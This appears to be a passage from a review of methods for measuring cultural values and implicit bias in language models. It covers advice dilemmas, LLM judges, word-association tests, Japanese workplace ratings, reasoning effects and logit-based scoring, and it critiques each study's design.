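| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities |

Unless the question numbers are misprints, the largest gap of any topic comes from comparing advice about a wife's career with trust in universities. The audit asked GPT-4o to match the dilemmas to the five survey variables, and GPT-4o agreed with the audit's pairing for seven of the ten. But this tested whether the themes fit, and would not necessarily reveal a wrong question number. Other survey questions fit the dilemmas better. Q38, for instance, asks whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, which is close to the eldest child's dilemma.

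Even a well-chosen question would be about a general rule, not one person's case. In a sounder test, people in each country would give advice on the same dilemmas, and the judges would rate it alongside the models' advice without knowing which was which.

The judges' ratings also have weaknesses. The two judges' ratings correlate at 0.575. If the judges are equally good and make independent errors, the reliability of their average is 2r / (1 + r), or (2 × 0.575) / 1.575 ≈ 0.73. That is adequate for averages over hundreds of responses, but shared errors would make the true figure lower. Because the judges saw the user's country, they could rate the same sentence differently for a Nigerian and a German. They also had to guess what the user had asked, since they did not see the dilemma.

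Comparisons that stay within the judges' scale are safer. The average rating was on the individualist side of 3 for every country, though only barely for India. The dilemmas probably encourage this, because most of the users say what they want before they ask. Some of the advice that counts as individualist is also just sensible. For example, a doctor has recommended therapy to the user with severe anxiety, and a devoted parent might well tell them to go. The clearest result is that adding the country sentence to a dilemma in the local language lowered the average rating from 3.94 to 3.74 in the nine other countries. The language, the dilemmas and the country shown to the judges stayed the same, so the models were probably adjusting their advice slightly to the stated country.

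### Real requests without written advice

The audit's author wrote its dilemmas, whereas Chen and colleagues took theirs from Reddit users seeking advice. One user must choose between moving to a city and staying in a small town, a choice similar to Lena's. GPT-4o labelled moving "fulfillment" and staying "stability", and then helped to group 2,288 such labels into four broad values.

The models in this study returned only the option they preferred, so the study is a forced-choice test, though with unusually realistic material. No judge has to interpret a long reply, but the study doesn't show what the models would have written to the user, which might have been a compromise. Reversing the order of the two options left about 92.5% of the choices unchanged, so a habit of choosing the first option can't explain much of the result.

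The models clearly preferred exploration and growth to benevolence and connection, but their preference for exploration and growth over achievement and impact was small enough to be due to chance. They also adapted to the subject, favouring security more often in the women's advice forum than in the careers forum.

This fits the audit's description of models as siding with the individual, but it could also reflect why people ask such questions. Someone who asks strangers whether to end a friendship often has a reason to end it. If preserving the relationship usually means staying in a bad one, a sensible adviser would often advise against it without valuing connection any less.

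### Judging other people's conduct

A model's explanation of someone's behavior can also show a cultural tendency. In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) gave models tasks that psychologists had used to compare East Asian and Western respondents. MIT Sloan's summary of the research, *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), gives the example of a colleague who makes a mistake. An observer can blame the colleague or circumstances such as the workload or unclear instructions. Earlier research had found that Americans tend to attribute behavior to the person, while Chinese people tend to attribute it to circumstances.

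Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, describes the procedure:

1. The model reads a short story about a person's behaviour.
2. It rates how far the person's character caused the behaviour, and how far the situation did.
3. The researchers reset the model and repeat the task, for 100 runs in English and 100 in Chinese.
4. They compare the average ratings in the two languages.

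The models were gpt-4-1106-preview and ERNIE-3.5-8K-0205, which is made by the Chinese company Baidu. Both put more weight on the situation when prompted in Chinese and more on character when prompted in English. Another task asked them to choose the best advertising slogan for products such as insurance. They chose slogans about protecting one's family more often in Chinese, and slogans about one's own peace of mind more often in English. When the researchers told a model in English to answer as an average person born and living in China, its answers resembled those it gave in Chinese.

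The attribution task is a good implicit measure because the story doesn't mention culture. But it measures a style of explanation, and someone who blames the situation does not necessarily value family or harmony more. The 100 runs also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they give a precise estimate of how a model responds to these stories but little information about whether it would respond the same way to others.

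Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, point out that the original tasks had only 4 to 12 items each. The original items were not public, so Sun and Wang wrote new ones. They tested eight newer models, four from American companies (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5) and four from Chinese companies (Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and ERNIE 4.5). On 30 attribution stories they found no overall effect of language, though GPT-4.1, ERNIE 4.5 and Qwen3-30B responded differently in the two languages. Their other tasks also gave mixed results, with different models affected each time.

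This is reason to doubt that the language effect is general, but the attribution part of the replication has a serious flaw. Sun and Wang told the models to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. Lu and colleagues had already found that such an instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so it could have removed the difference the task was meant to detect. The replication also used temperature 0 and asked for reasons with every answer, and either change could have affected the results.

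Farid and colleagues asked models more directly whether an action is morally permissible. On the UniMoral dilemmas, their 13 open models matched English speakers best and Hindi speakers worst. They also used two sets of English-language items and one set of Chinese items, translated into all six languages. The models matched the Chinese annotators best when prompted in Russian, with an F1 of only 0.51, and English, Chinese and Spanish were close behind. Chinese should have given the best match if prompting in Chinese made the models judge by Chinese norms. The prompt language changed the models' judgments, but did not reliably move them toward the views of the people who speak it.

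The researchers also examined the reasons that Qwen3.5-27B gave, using Llama-3.3-70B as the judge. In five languages, the explanations relied most on utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one with the best consequences. In Hindi they relied most on duty. This could be a real cultural difference, and it fits earlier research on South Asia, but the judge was also less accurate in Hindi. When an expert scored 40 of the explanations, the judge's average error on these ethical frameworks was 0.14 in Hindi and 0.07 in English. On the same scale, duty had a share of only 0.38 in Hindi.

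### A fitting reply in a Japanese office

Human raters can replace the judge if a study has enough of them. For *Evaluating the cultural alignment of multilingual LLMs in typical Japanese workplace scenarios*, Gao, Shimizu and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 scenarios in Japanese, five for each of Hofstede's dimensions, and recruited raters who had worked full-time in a Japanese company for at least a year. In one scenario, the model plays a junior employee who notices a serious error in a senior colleague's report as a meeting is ending. A fitting reply raises the error indirectly or waits for a private moment, while a blunt correction in front of everyone fails even if its grammar is polite.

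In 1,718 sessions, raters saw one reply from each of five models, without the models' names, and answered five questions about each on a scale from 1 to 5. The last question asked about overall cultural fit:

| Model | Average cultural fit |
|---|---|
| Phi-4-14B | 3.50 |
| GLM-4-9B | 3.47 |
| LLM-jp-3-13B | 3.43 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.33 |

LLM-jp, the only model developed in Japan, did not come first. To explain why, Gao and colleagues used the other four questions, which they grouped into language, cultural values and social strategy. They argue that LLM-jp produces polite forms well but often uses them inappropriately. For example, its replies to the collectivism scenarios scored 3.15 on cultural values, compared with 3.48 for Phi.

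The data support this only partly. LLM-jp led Phi on polite language by just 0.004 points, and it scored highest of all the models on one measure of strategy. Raters' answers to the questions within each dimension were also closely correlated (Cronbach's alpha of 0.91 to 0.95, where 1 is the maximum), so many raters may have formed one general impression and repeated it, which would make it hard to separate politeness from judgment. The best and worst models were only 0.17 points apart overall, while ratings of a single model typically varied by 0.8 to 0.9 points.

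About half of the raters were over 50, so the scores may favour the manners of an older generation. The scores also measure whether a model can play a Japanese employee convincingly, which a model with no particular preference for hierarchy could do well.

### Recognising a value and holding it

The gap between skill and preference is widest when the model only has to work out what other people believe. Liu, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Grasp Implicit Cultural Values?*, tested this with CQ-Bench, a set of invented conversations among four or five characters. For each conversation, they drew five statements from the World Values Survey and a related collection, and randomly assigned attitudes toward each statement. The characters might all reject the idea that theirs is the only acceptable religion. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a conversation that conveyed these attitudes without stating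 them.

In three separate tasks, the tested model picks the characters' attitude to a given statement, selects the story's values from a list of 15, and names the values without a list. GPT-4o scores the last task, giving each value 1 point if the answer covers it fully and 0.5 if partly. Its agreement with people who scored 25 stories was 0.864.

| Respondent | Picking the attitude (F1) | Selecting the values (F1) |
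|---|---|---|
| Three people | 0.689 | 0.768 |
| o1 | 0.622 | 0.809 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.635 | 0.814 |

Many errors in the first task were errors of degree, such as confusing "not often" with "not at all often". Once the researchers merged similar answers, DeepSeek-R1's score rose to 0.837. Both models are now old and the human sample is tiny, but the models could clearly understand the stories.

None of these scores measures which values a model favours. Liu and colleagues assigned the attitudes at random, so the right answer is "agree" in one story and "disagree" in another. A model that would always advise Lena to go to the city could still get full marks for recognising that her father believes in duty. A model that misses the father's belief may have misread the story.

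A possible sign of preference did appear while the researchers were making the stories. Characters sometimes argued against the attitude they were supposed to hold, especially when it conflicted with prevailing social norms. One such attitude was that children suffer if women go to work. When asked to correct these lines, GPT-4o-mini tended to keep the original stance, so the researchers used GPT-4o instead. The model writing the stories may have reverted to its default attitude, or it may have added objections to make the conversations realistic.

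## Word-association and sentence-completion tests for stereotypes

Unlike dilemmas and requests for advice, association and sentence-completion tests usually record only which words a model puts together, not a decision about what someone should do. Researchers developed most of these tests to find stereotypes about race, gender and other groups, not to study cultural values. But some studies treat the scores as measures of a model's hidden attitudes, and the same method could pair words with values instead of groups.

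### The human test and the dispute about it

In the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a person sorts words as quickly as possible using two keys. In one round, men's names share a key with career words, and women's names share the other key with family words. Another round reverses the pairings. If the person is faster in the first round, the researcher concludes that they associate men with careers and women with family more strongly than the reverse.

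The usual score is the difference between a person's average response times in the two rounds, divided by the standard deviation of their response times. Someone who averages 700 milliseconds in the first round and 850 in the second, with a standard deviation of 300, scores (850 − 700) / 300 = 0.5. The score is relative, so it can't show whether the person links men with careers, women with family, or both.

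Psychologists disagree about what this score means. Apsel and Jones (2026) review the dispute in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*. People who express egalitarian views often show a bias on the IAT, and IAT scores correlate only weakly with the attitudes people report. Many psychologists used to think the test revealed personal attitudes that people can't or won't report. A newer view is that it mostly reflects patterns in people's surroundings. Someone who has heard hundreds of stories about mothers at home and fathers at work may quickly link mothers with home and fathers with work without approving of the arrangement. Researchers also disagree about how well IAT scores predict behaviour.

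The newer view fits language models well because they learn from which words occur together. But under this view, a high score is also weaker evidence that a model or a person holds a value.

### From word distances to missing words

The earliest versions for language models replaced response times with distances. A model represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures this with the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The association of a name w with home words rather than office words is:

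s(w) = average cosine(w, home words) − average cosine(w, office words)

If the name Julia has an average cosine of 0.40 with home words and 0.25 with office words, its score is the difference, 0.15. If Ben's averages are 0.28 and 0.33, its score is −0.05. A real test uses several names for each gender and divides the difference between the two groups' average scores by the standard deviation of the scores across all the names. *Bias in AI systems*, a review, reports that WEAT has revealed persistent gender and racial associations. A later version of the test, which Lin and Li describe in their survey, puts the words into sentences with almost no other content, because newer models give a word a different vector in each context.

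CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet use sentences instead of isolated words. Each CrowS-Pairs item has two nearly identical sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. A pair might be "Julia stayed home with the children" and "Ben stayed home with the children". The researcher hides the shared words one at a time, adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives them, and counts how often the stereotyped sentence gets the higher total. For an unbiased model, this should happen in half of the pairs. In StereoSet's fill-in items, the model chooses between a stereotyped word, an anti-stereotyped word and an unrelated one. The unrelated word helps to show whether the model picks words that make sense in the sentence.

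Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022) point out a weakness in each method. Adding up the probabilities of hidden words treats the words as independent, which they aren't, and the other words in a fill-in sentence can influence the answer in ways the researcher didn't intend. Their paper, *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, still uses fill-in sentences, but to study values instead of stereotypes.

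They turned Hofstede's 24 questions and 238 from the World Values Survey into sentences such as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ___", which the model could complete with "important" or "unimportant". They machine-translated the sentences into 13 languages, each standing for one country, such as Urdu for Pakistan and Greek for Greece. The models were mBERT, XLM and XLM-R, which predict a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. The score was the log-probability of the word at the high end of the scale minus that of the word at the low end.

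The models' scores differed between languages, but none of the correlations with the survey results was statistically significant. For the World Values Survey categories, the correlations ranged from −0.38 to 0.50. With only 13 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be significant, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The models also often ranked the countries differently. XLM and XLM-R gave similar rankings on political interest (a correlation of 0.81), but not on religious values (−0.31).

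The scoring may explain part of this failure, because it doesn't correct for how common each answer word is. Suppose a model gives "important" a probability of 0.08 in the sentence about home life and "unimportant" a probability of 0.001, making "important" 80 times as likely. If the ratio is the same in "This is ___", it reflects how common the words are rather than support for family time. Word frequencies differ between languages, so a difference between Greek and Urdu scores may partly reflect their vocabularies. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the score for a neutral sentence.

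All these results are now dated, because the three models are from 2018 to 2020 and can't hold a conversation. Outsiders also can't access the word vectors or full probabilities of many later models, so researchers needed tests that work with ordinary text.

In a sentence-completion test, the model finishes a sentence in its own words. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) gave 77 models openings such as "We are…". They report that nearly all the base models, which have had no later training as assistants, favoured the speaker's group and disparaged outsiders. Only some of the models with later training did so. Because the openings name no group, the result shows a general us-and-them pattern and doesn't link any particular culture with any value.

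### Julia, Ben and fourteen words

Several recent studies use a word-pairing test that Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in a preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*. The journal PNAS published a revised version, *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025). The researchers began with GPT-4, which did well on existing bias tests. For example, when a question didn't give enough information to answer it, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time.

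In the new test, the model gets a shuffled list of words and must write one of two names after each. A typical list has seven words about home, such as "wedding" and "children", and seven about work, such as "salary" and "office". The names are Julia and Ben. The score is:

bias = (home words given to Julia / all words given to Julia) + (office words given to Ben / all words given to Ben) − 1

Suppose a model gives Julia six home words and two office words, and Ben one home word and five office words. Its score is 6/8 + 5/6 − 1 = 0.58. Scores range from −1 for a perfectly reversed answer to 1 for a perfectly stereotyped one.

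The formula divides by the number of words each name received. Apsel and Jones, who reused the test, describe dividing by the number of words in each category, which gives 6/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.57 for the same answer. The results are usually this close, but they can differ much more if a model gives most of the words to one name. If Julia gets a single home word and Ben gets the other 13 words, the original formula gives 1/1 + 7/13 − 1 = 0.54, and dividing by category gives 1/7 + 7/7 − 1 = 0.14. That answer shows a strong preference for writing "Ben" and hardly any stereotype, so the second score seems more sensible.

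Bai and colleagues tested eight models: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Alpaca-7B and the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 Chat. They took 21 stereotypes from human IAT studies. Nine were about race, four about gender, three about religion and five about health (which included age). They varied the instructions, names and words to produce 33,600 different prompts.

On average across the models, 19 of the 21 associations were statistically significant. One of these, for sexual orientation, favoured gay people. The bias was strongest for race. In one answer, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black". It was less biased about school subjects, assigning five of the seven humanities subjects to "girl" and five of the seven sciences to "boy", a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. The larger models tended to show more bias than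 Alpaca-7B and the smallest Llama.

The average score was about 0.4 standard deviations above zero. This is a clear bias, though individual answers varied a lot around the average. The overall t value of 76 is so large mainly because there were so many prompts.

### From associations to decisions

For each stereotype, Bai and colleagues also wrote a related decision for the model to make. In one, the model describes Julia and Ben, a young married couple, then suggests which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. In another, it describes a Black and a White preschooler in a drawing competition, then assigns one child to draw "painful" and the other "joyful". No single answer would be outrageous, so the bias appears only over many decisions.

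The models tended to choose the options that disadvantaged the marginalised group. GPT-4, for example, more often recommended candidates with African, Asian, Hispanic and Arabic names for clerical jobs and candidates with Caucasian names for supervisory ones. If each decision was a choice between two assignments, the reported t value of 36 implies that about 61% of decisions went in the biased direction, compared with 50% by chance. The models refused about 20% of the decisions but none of the word lists.

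The decisions are relative, since giving one workshop to Ben means giving the other to Julia. GPT-4 was less biased when the researchers asked it about one person at a time. For example, it nearly always approved of a woman studying science. The relative format may exaggerate a slight preference, as forced-choice dilemmas can.

To test whether the associations predicted the decisions, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt. Each one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by 2.68. If a model with a score of 0 makes the biased decision half the time, a model with a score of 1 would make it about 73% of the time, and one with a score of 0.58, as in the example above, would make it about 64% of the time.

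This link is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4 had just written the word pairings when it made the decision. It may have chosen Julia for the wedding workshop to stay consistent with the pairing "wedding – Julia" in its own text. Bai and colleagues combined the tasks to match each score with one decision, as in a study of individual people. A better test would run the tasks separately and check whether the stereotypes, or models, with the highest association scores also produce the most biased decisions.

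They also compared the word test with one based on distances between vectors. GPT-4's vectors weren't available, so they used OpenAI's separate embedding models. The two measures correlated at 0.36 for individual prompts and 0.72 when averaged by stereotype, and the word test predicted GPT-4's decisions better. The word test had an advantage, though, because only it used GPT-4's own answers. *RPAM* (2026) presents a newer association measure that it describes as a good predictor of models' outputs.

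### Direct questions about the same stereotypes

*Explicit vs. Implicit* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares implicit and explicit measures of six stereotypes. For the implicit measure, a model completed sentences such as "___ relates to career as ___ relates to family" with two words from a list of ten, five for each group. The researchers counted an answer as stereotyped only if both words fitted the stereotype. For the explicit measure, they filled in the blanks with group names, such as "men" and "women", and asked the model how much it agreed. They call this step self-reflection, although the model rates a general statement rather than its own earlier answer.

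These averages across the six stereotypes come from the study's detailed scores, where 1 means that every answer was stereotyped:

| Model | Implicit | Explicit | Implicit, race only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

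The gap is large, but the two scores have different baselines. On the implicit measure, a model that picked two different words at random would give a stereotyped answer with a probability of 5/10 × 5/9, or about 0.28. On the explicit measure, a model with no opinion could answer "neutral" every time and score 0. Part of the gap in every row therefore comes from the scoring. The implicit race scores of GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B are no higher than chance. The implicit gender scores are too high for chance to explain, ranging from 0.73 to 1.00 for male- and female-dominated occupations, for example.

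Zhao and colleagues also compared base versions of Llama models. As size and training data increased, explicit bias fell but implicit bias rose. They then trained two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, to prefer harmless replies. Explicit bias dropped almost to zero, while implicit bias stayed about the same. They conclude that this kind of training suppresses what a model says about groups without changing its associations much. That is plausible, but some of the rise with size may reflect better understanding of the instructions, since a small model that struggles with the task will answer partly at random and score closer to 0.28.

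*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, in English and Spanish. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but in word-pairing tests they matched negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender" in most categories.

This gap between the two measures doesn't appear for every topic. Oldenhof and colleagues found that models associated Straattaal, the Dutch youth variety, with people from migrant backgrounds both on the word test and in direct ratings, which resembled those of human participants. An obvious explanation is that developers train models not to endorse claims about race or gender, but have no reason to stop them from saying who uses a word. If so, the gap shows where later training has discouraged an answer, but it doesn't show that the associations are a model's true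 opinion.

### What reasoning changes

The models Bai and colleagues tested answered without a separate reasoning step, unlike many newer models. Apsel and Jones repeated the test with and without reasoning, using the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias in the original study. They tested each stereotype 50 times in each condition.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
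| GPT-4.1, compared with o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |
| Average | 0.488 | 0.299 |

The reductions for the OpenAI and Anthropic models were statistically significant, but the changes for the other two were not. The Claude result is the clearest because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. The OpenAI comparison involves two different models, so differences in their training may also have contributed. Llama had no built-in reasoning setting, so the researchers prompted it to reason step by step.

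Apsel and Jones tested one explanation, that reasoning weakens all associations, using words that people rate as neutral but that usually appear alongside positive or negative words. "Restore" often precedes words like "peace" and "health", while "cause" often precedes "damage" and "illness". The models tended to pair "restore" and similar words with pleasant words, and reasoning did not significantly change this.

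The reduction may therefore be specific to sensitive social topics. Apsel and Jones suggest that the models that improved may have recognised a stereotype while reasoning and avoided it, in line with their training. However, they did not analyse the models' written reasoning. They also note that a lower score could mean less bias in general or just a better answer on this test. In either case, researchers should report whether reasoning was on, because turning it on changed Claude Opus 4.1's score more than switching to any of the other models without reasoning would have.

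### Which country comes to mind

An association test can also let the model choose the group. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) did this with countries in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* They wrote 1,320 questions on 66 topics, such as traditional dances and the values that shape family life. None of the questions names a country, and each ends with an instruction to answer briefly and choose a place. They asked eight models the questions in 24 languages and used GPT-4o-mini to identify the places in the answers. When they checked 264 of the answers, GPT-4o-mini was correct on 98%.

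The models usually chose a country where the language of the question is official. Japan or the United States generally came next:

| Model | Share of answers about countries that use the language | Mentions of Japan | Mentions of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 811 | 944 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65% | 1,601 | 1,200 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 2,701 | 1,074 |
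| Command R | 43% | 936 | 2,064 |
| Magistral Small | 73% | 1,754 | 1,254 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 69% | 2,104 | 1,006 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 71% | 1,861 | 483 |

The last two columns exclude answers in a country's own official language. Each model answered 31,680 questions, so even Llama 4 Maverick mentioned Japan in fewer than one answer in ten.

The title exaggerates Japan's lead. Mentions of the United States in English answers don't count towards its total, but mentions of Japan do, and English accounts for 2,893 of Japan's 13,261 mentions. Without the answers in English and Japanese, Japan's lead over the United States shrinks from 39% to 18%, and each country leads in 11 of the remaining 22 languages. Japan's prominence is still surprising, especially in English, where the models mentioned it about 27 times per 100 questions. The United States leads on questions about geography and the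 economy, and Japan doesn't lead on politics or history either.

*Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, an earlier study by Wang, Jiao and colleagues, reported that GPT models often answered questions in other languages based on English-speaking culture. The newer models instead mostly chose places where people speak the language of the question, but the instruction to choose a place may have encouraged this.

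To see when the preference develops, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared open models before and after their later training, in English only. They scored how evenly the answers were spread across countries, from 0 if the model always chose the same country to 1 for a perfectly even spread. Later training lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.66 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.81 to 0.63 for Mistral 7B, but hardly changed it for Gemma 2 9B. The models usually named more countries after this training, but the answers became more concentrated on a few of them.

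The OLMo developers released versions from several stages of training, so the models' answers can be compared across stages. The evenness score of OLMo 2 32B fell from 0.77 to 0.65 after training on example replies, then recovered to 0.71 by the end of training. The other three OLMo models also became less even after the example replies, and recovered little or not at all. The example replies are therefore a more likely source of the concentration than the original training text. The researchers did not examine these replies, so they can't say why Japan appears so often.

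These results don't show that the models prefer Japanese values. A model that describes Japan when asked about family life is only using Japan as an example, perhaps because people write about Japan as a distinctive culture more often than about, say, Belgium. Arif and colleagues found that when nobody named a country, models' advice best fitted the norms of English-speaking countries. Both results can be true, because the country a model uses as an example of "a culture" need not be the one whose norms shape its advice.

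### Is an association a value?

Some associations come from meanings that have nothing to do with people. "Dark" and "black" appear in phrases about night, danger and bad moods, while "light" and "white" appear in more cheerful ones. Bai and colleagues found stronger negative associations with the word "black" than with African names, and none with Asian or Hispanic names. A general dislike of minority groups would not easily explain that pattern. Apsel and Jones similarly suggest that reasoning had little effect on the skin-colour stereotype because words such as "dark" have other meanings.

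The instructions can also create an association or make it look stronger. A model must write a name after every word, even if it doesn't associate the word with either name. Sorting by stereotype is an obvious way to complete the task, just as applying a rule to the Straattaal words was for the Dutch participants. The 14 choices in one answer also aren't independent, because a model that has written "home – Julia" and "office – Ben" is more likely to sort the remaining words the same way. A slight preference can therefore produce a perfect score. Allowing the answer "either" would show how much of the pattern depends on forcing a choice.

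Many associations are also accurate. In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (2024), a blog post on Bai and colleagues' preprint, Jessica Hullman argues that we probably want models to associate yoga with women more than with men, since more women do it, at least in Western countries. A model also needs to know that men have historically worked outside the home more often than women. Zhao and colleagues chose their occupations from US labour statistics because men or women dominate them, so high scores on those items may show that a model knows who does the jobs. Bai and colleagues don't want a model with no associations, because it might not be able to recognise a stereotype.

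Hullman also questions the size of the effects, because researchers have no agreed way to sample prompts and a determined researcher can usually find some that produce a large bias. The results also depend on the language. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4 had consistently low bias scores in French and unexpectedly high ones in English.

The best reply is that the associations have consequences. A model that pairs Ben with "management" and then gives him the management workshop does more than repeat a fact about society, and a woman misses the workshop even if the model says women are equally capable. This is a reason to think that associations matter, but it doesn't establish that they are values. GPT-4's decision could come from a belief about what Julia and Ben would enjoy, or from completing familiar patterns, without any view about what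 women should do.

If a model repeatedly assigns better jobs to one group in separate decisions, it treats the groups unequally, even if its statements support equality. The word pairings can help researchers decide where to look for unequal treatment, but they don't establish that the model values inequality. They provide even less evidence about values such as tradition or self-direction, which don't appear in them.

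### Pairing actions with evaluations

A value is a view about what is good or important. To test for one, researchers would have to pair actions with evaluations, rather than groups with attributes. In Lena's case, the two actions could be "follows her father's wishes" and "chooses her own work". The list would mix favourable words, such as "wise" and "admirable", with unfavourable ones, such as "foolish" and "selfish", and the model would write one of the two actions after each word.

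The scoring could stay almost the same. Suppose there are seven favourable and seven unfavourable words, and the model assigns five favourable and two unfavourable words to "chooses her own work". The version by category gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43 in favour of self-direction. Repeating the calculation over many pairs of actions would give a score for the dimension.

The list should also include descriptive words, such as "modern", "old-fashioned", "common" and "rare". If a model links choosing one's own work with "modern" but not with "admirable", the result reflects information about social change rather than a preference. The test should leave out names and nationalities, because they would make the scores measure stereotypes about cultures again.

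People from several countries should take the same test, as Oldenhof and colleagues' participants did with the Straattaal test. They should also help write it. *JUBAKU* (2026), a test of Japanese stereotypes, uses dialogues that native speakers wrote about subjects such as hierarchy and regional dialects. Nine Japanese models picked the unbiased reply only 23% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing and 91% for people. The models did better on three tests adapted from English ones. The writers looked for dialogues that models would get wrong, so the 23% doesn't show how often bias appears in everyday use. But a translated test could easily have missed these subjects.

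Such a test would be less implicit than the usual word pairing, because asking a model whether "admirable" goes with obedience or independence is close to asking which is more admirable. Arora and colleagues' unfinished sentences have the same limitation. A model that fills in "important" is almost answering the original survey question. But of the tests in this section, theirs comes closest to measuring a cultural value, because it links a way of living with a judgment of its worth.

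## Token probabilities and internal activations as evidence of values

If a model answers A to Lena's dilemma, the letter alone doesn't show whether B was a close second or was never likely. Researchers who run a model on their own computers can look up how likely each letter was. They can also record or change the activations inside its layers. Some researchers treat these probabilities and activations as better evidence of a model's real values than anything it writes.

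### From two logits to a score

For a dilemma with two options, researchers usually apply the standard formula for turning logits into probabilities to the two letters alone:

P = exp(z+) / (exp(z+) + exp(z−))

Here z+ is the logit of the letter that stands for the counted pole, and z− is the logit of the other letter. If A, the city job, stands for the counted pole and the logits are 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B, then P = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. Logits of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because P depends only on the difference between them.

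If the model always answers with one of the two letters, P is the pole share it would reach over many runs at temperature 1, so one calculation can replace hundreds of samples. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) gives this as a reason for using probabilities, and adds that they almost eliminate answers that software can't interpret. *Look at the Text* (2024) traces the practice to early models such as GPT-3, which followed instructions poorly, so researchers ranked the probabilities of the possible answers instead of trying to interpret the text.

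The formula uses only the probabilities of the two letters. If A has a probability of 0.0073 and B has 0.0027, P is still 0.73, even though the model would begin its answer with something else 99% of the time, such as the "I" of "I can't decide this for her". A study should therefore report the total probability of the two letters alongside P.

Answers in words need more care. For Qwen and Llama models, *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) also had to read the probability of the second word, because "Strongly Agree" and "Strongly Disagree" begin with the same token. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) uses words instead of letters. It adds up the probabilities of "Acceptable", "Yes" and their lower-case forms, does the same for the opposite answers, and compares the logarithms of the two totals. It uses logarithms because the probability of "acceptable" was below 0.1 in 59% of its examples, and a tenfold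 rise from 0.001 to 0.01 would barely show on an ordinary probability scale.

### Ten survey questions as 600 dilemmas

Dang, Kieu and Masud applied the formula to culture in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (June 2026). They turned the ten World Values Survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map into 600 two-option scenarios about family, work and the law. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote candidate scenarios, and the researchers chose the final set. They used 300 to develop a way of changing the models' answers and kept the other 300 for testing.

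In one scenario, used instead of a question about the importance of religion, the model must support or oppose a company's proposal to replace religious holidays with elective ones. Supporting it presumably counts as secular, although a Hindu employee of a firm that closes for Christmas might do so for religious reasons.

Claude Opus 4.7 and two people, one from India and one from Vietnam, checked whether each of the 300 test scenarios was neutral, realistic and a good fit for its survey question. At least two of the three passed 296 scenarios, and all three passed 239. But they rarely flagged the same scenarios. Claude judged 25 scenarios not neutral, one person judged 15 not neutral, and the other judged none. Agreement statistics corrected for chance were close to zero, which can happen when nearly everything passes. The results suggest that few scenarios are obviously bad, but not that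 the annotators could reliably identify the biased ones.

A survey of 65 Vietnamese people provides better evidence. Each person answered the ten original questions and three scenarios for each question. For six of the ten questions, direct answers were significantly related to scenario choices on at least one of two statistical tests.

| Survey question | Correlation between direct answer and scenario choices | Significant on at least one test |
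|---|---|---|
| Importance of God | 0.65 | Yes |
| Respect for authority | 0.58 | Yes |
| Homosexuality | 0.57 | Yes |
| Qualities children should learn | 0.41 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.20 | No |
| Signing petitions | 0.13 | No |
| National pride | 0.12 | No |
| Abortion | 0.07 | Yes, on the other test |
| National priorities | −0.11 | No |
| Trust in other people | −0.30 | Yes |

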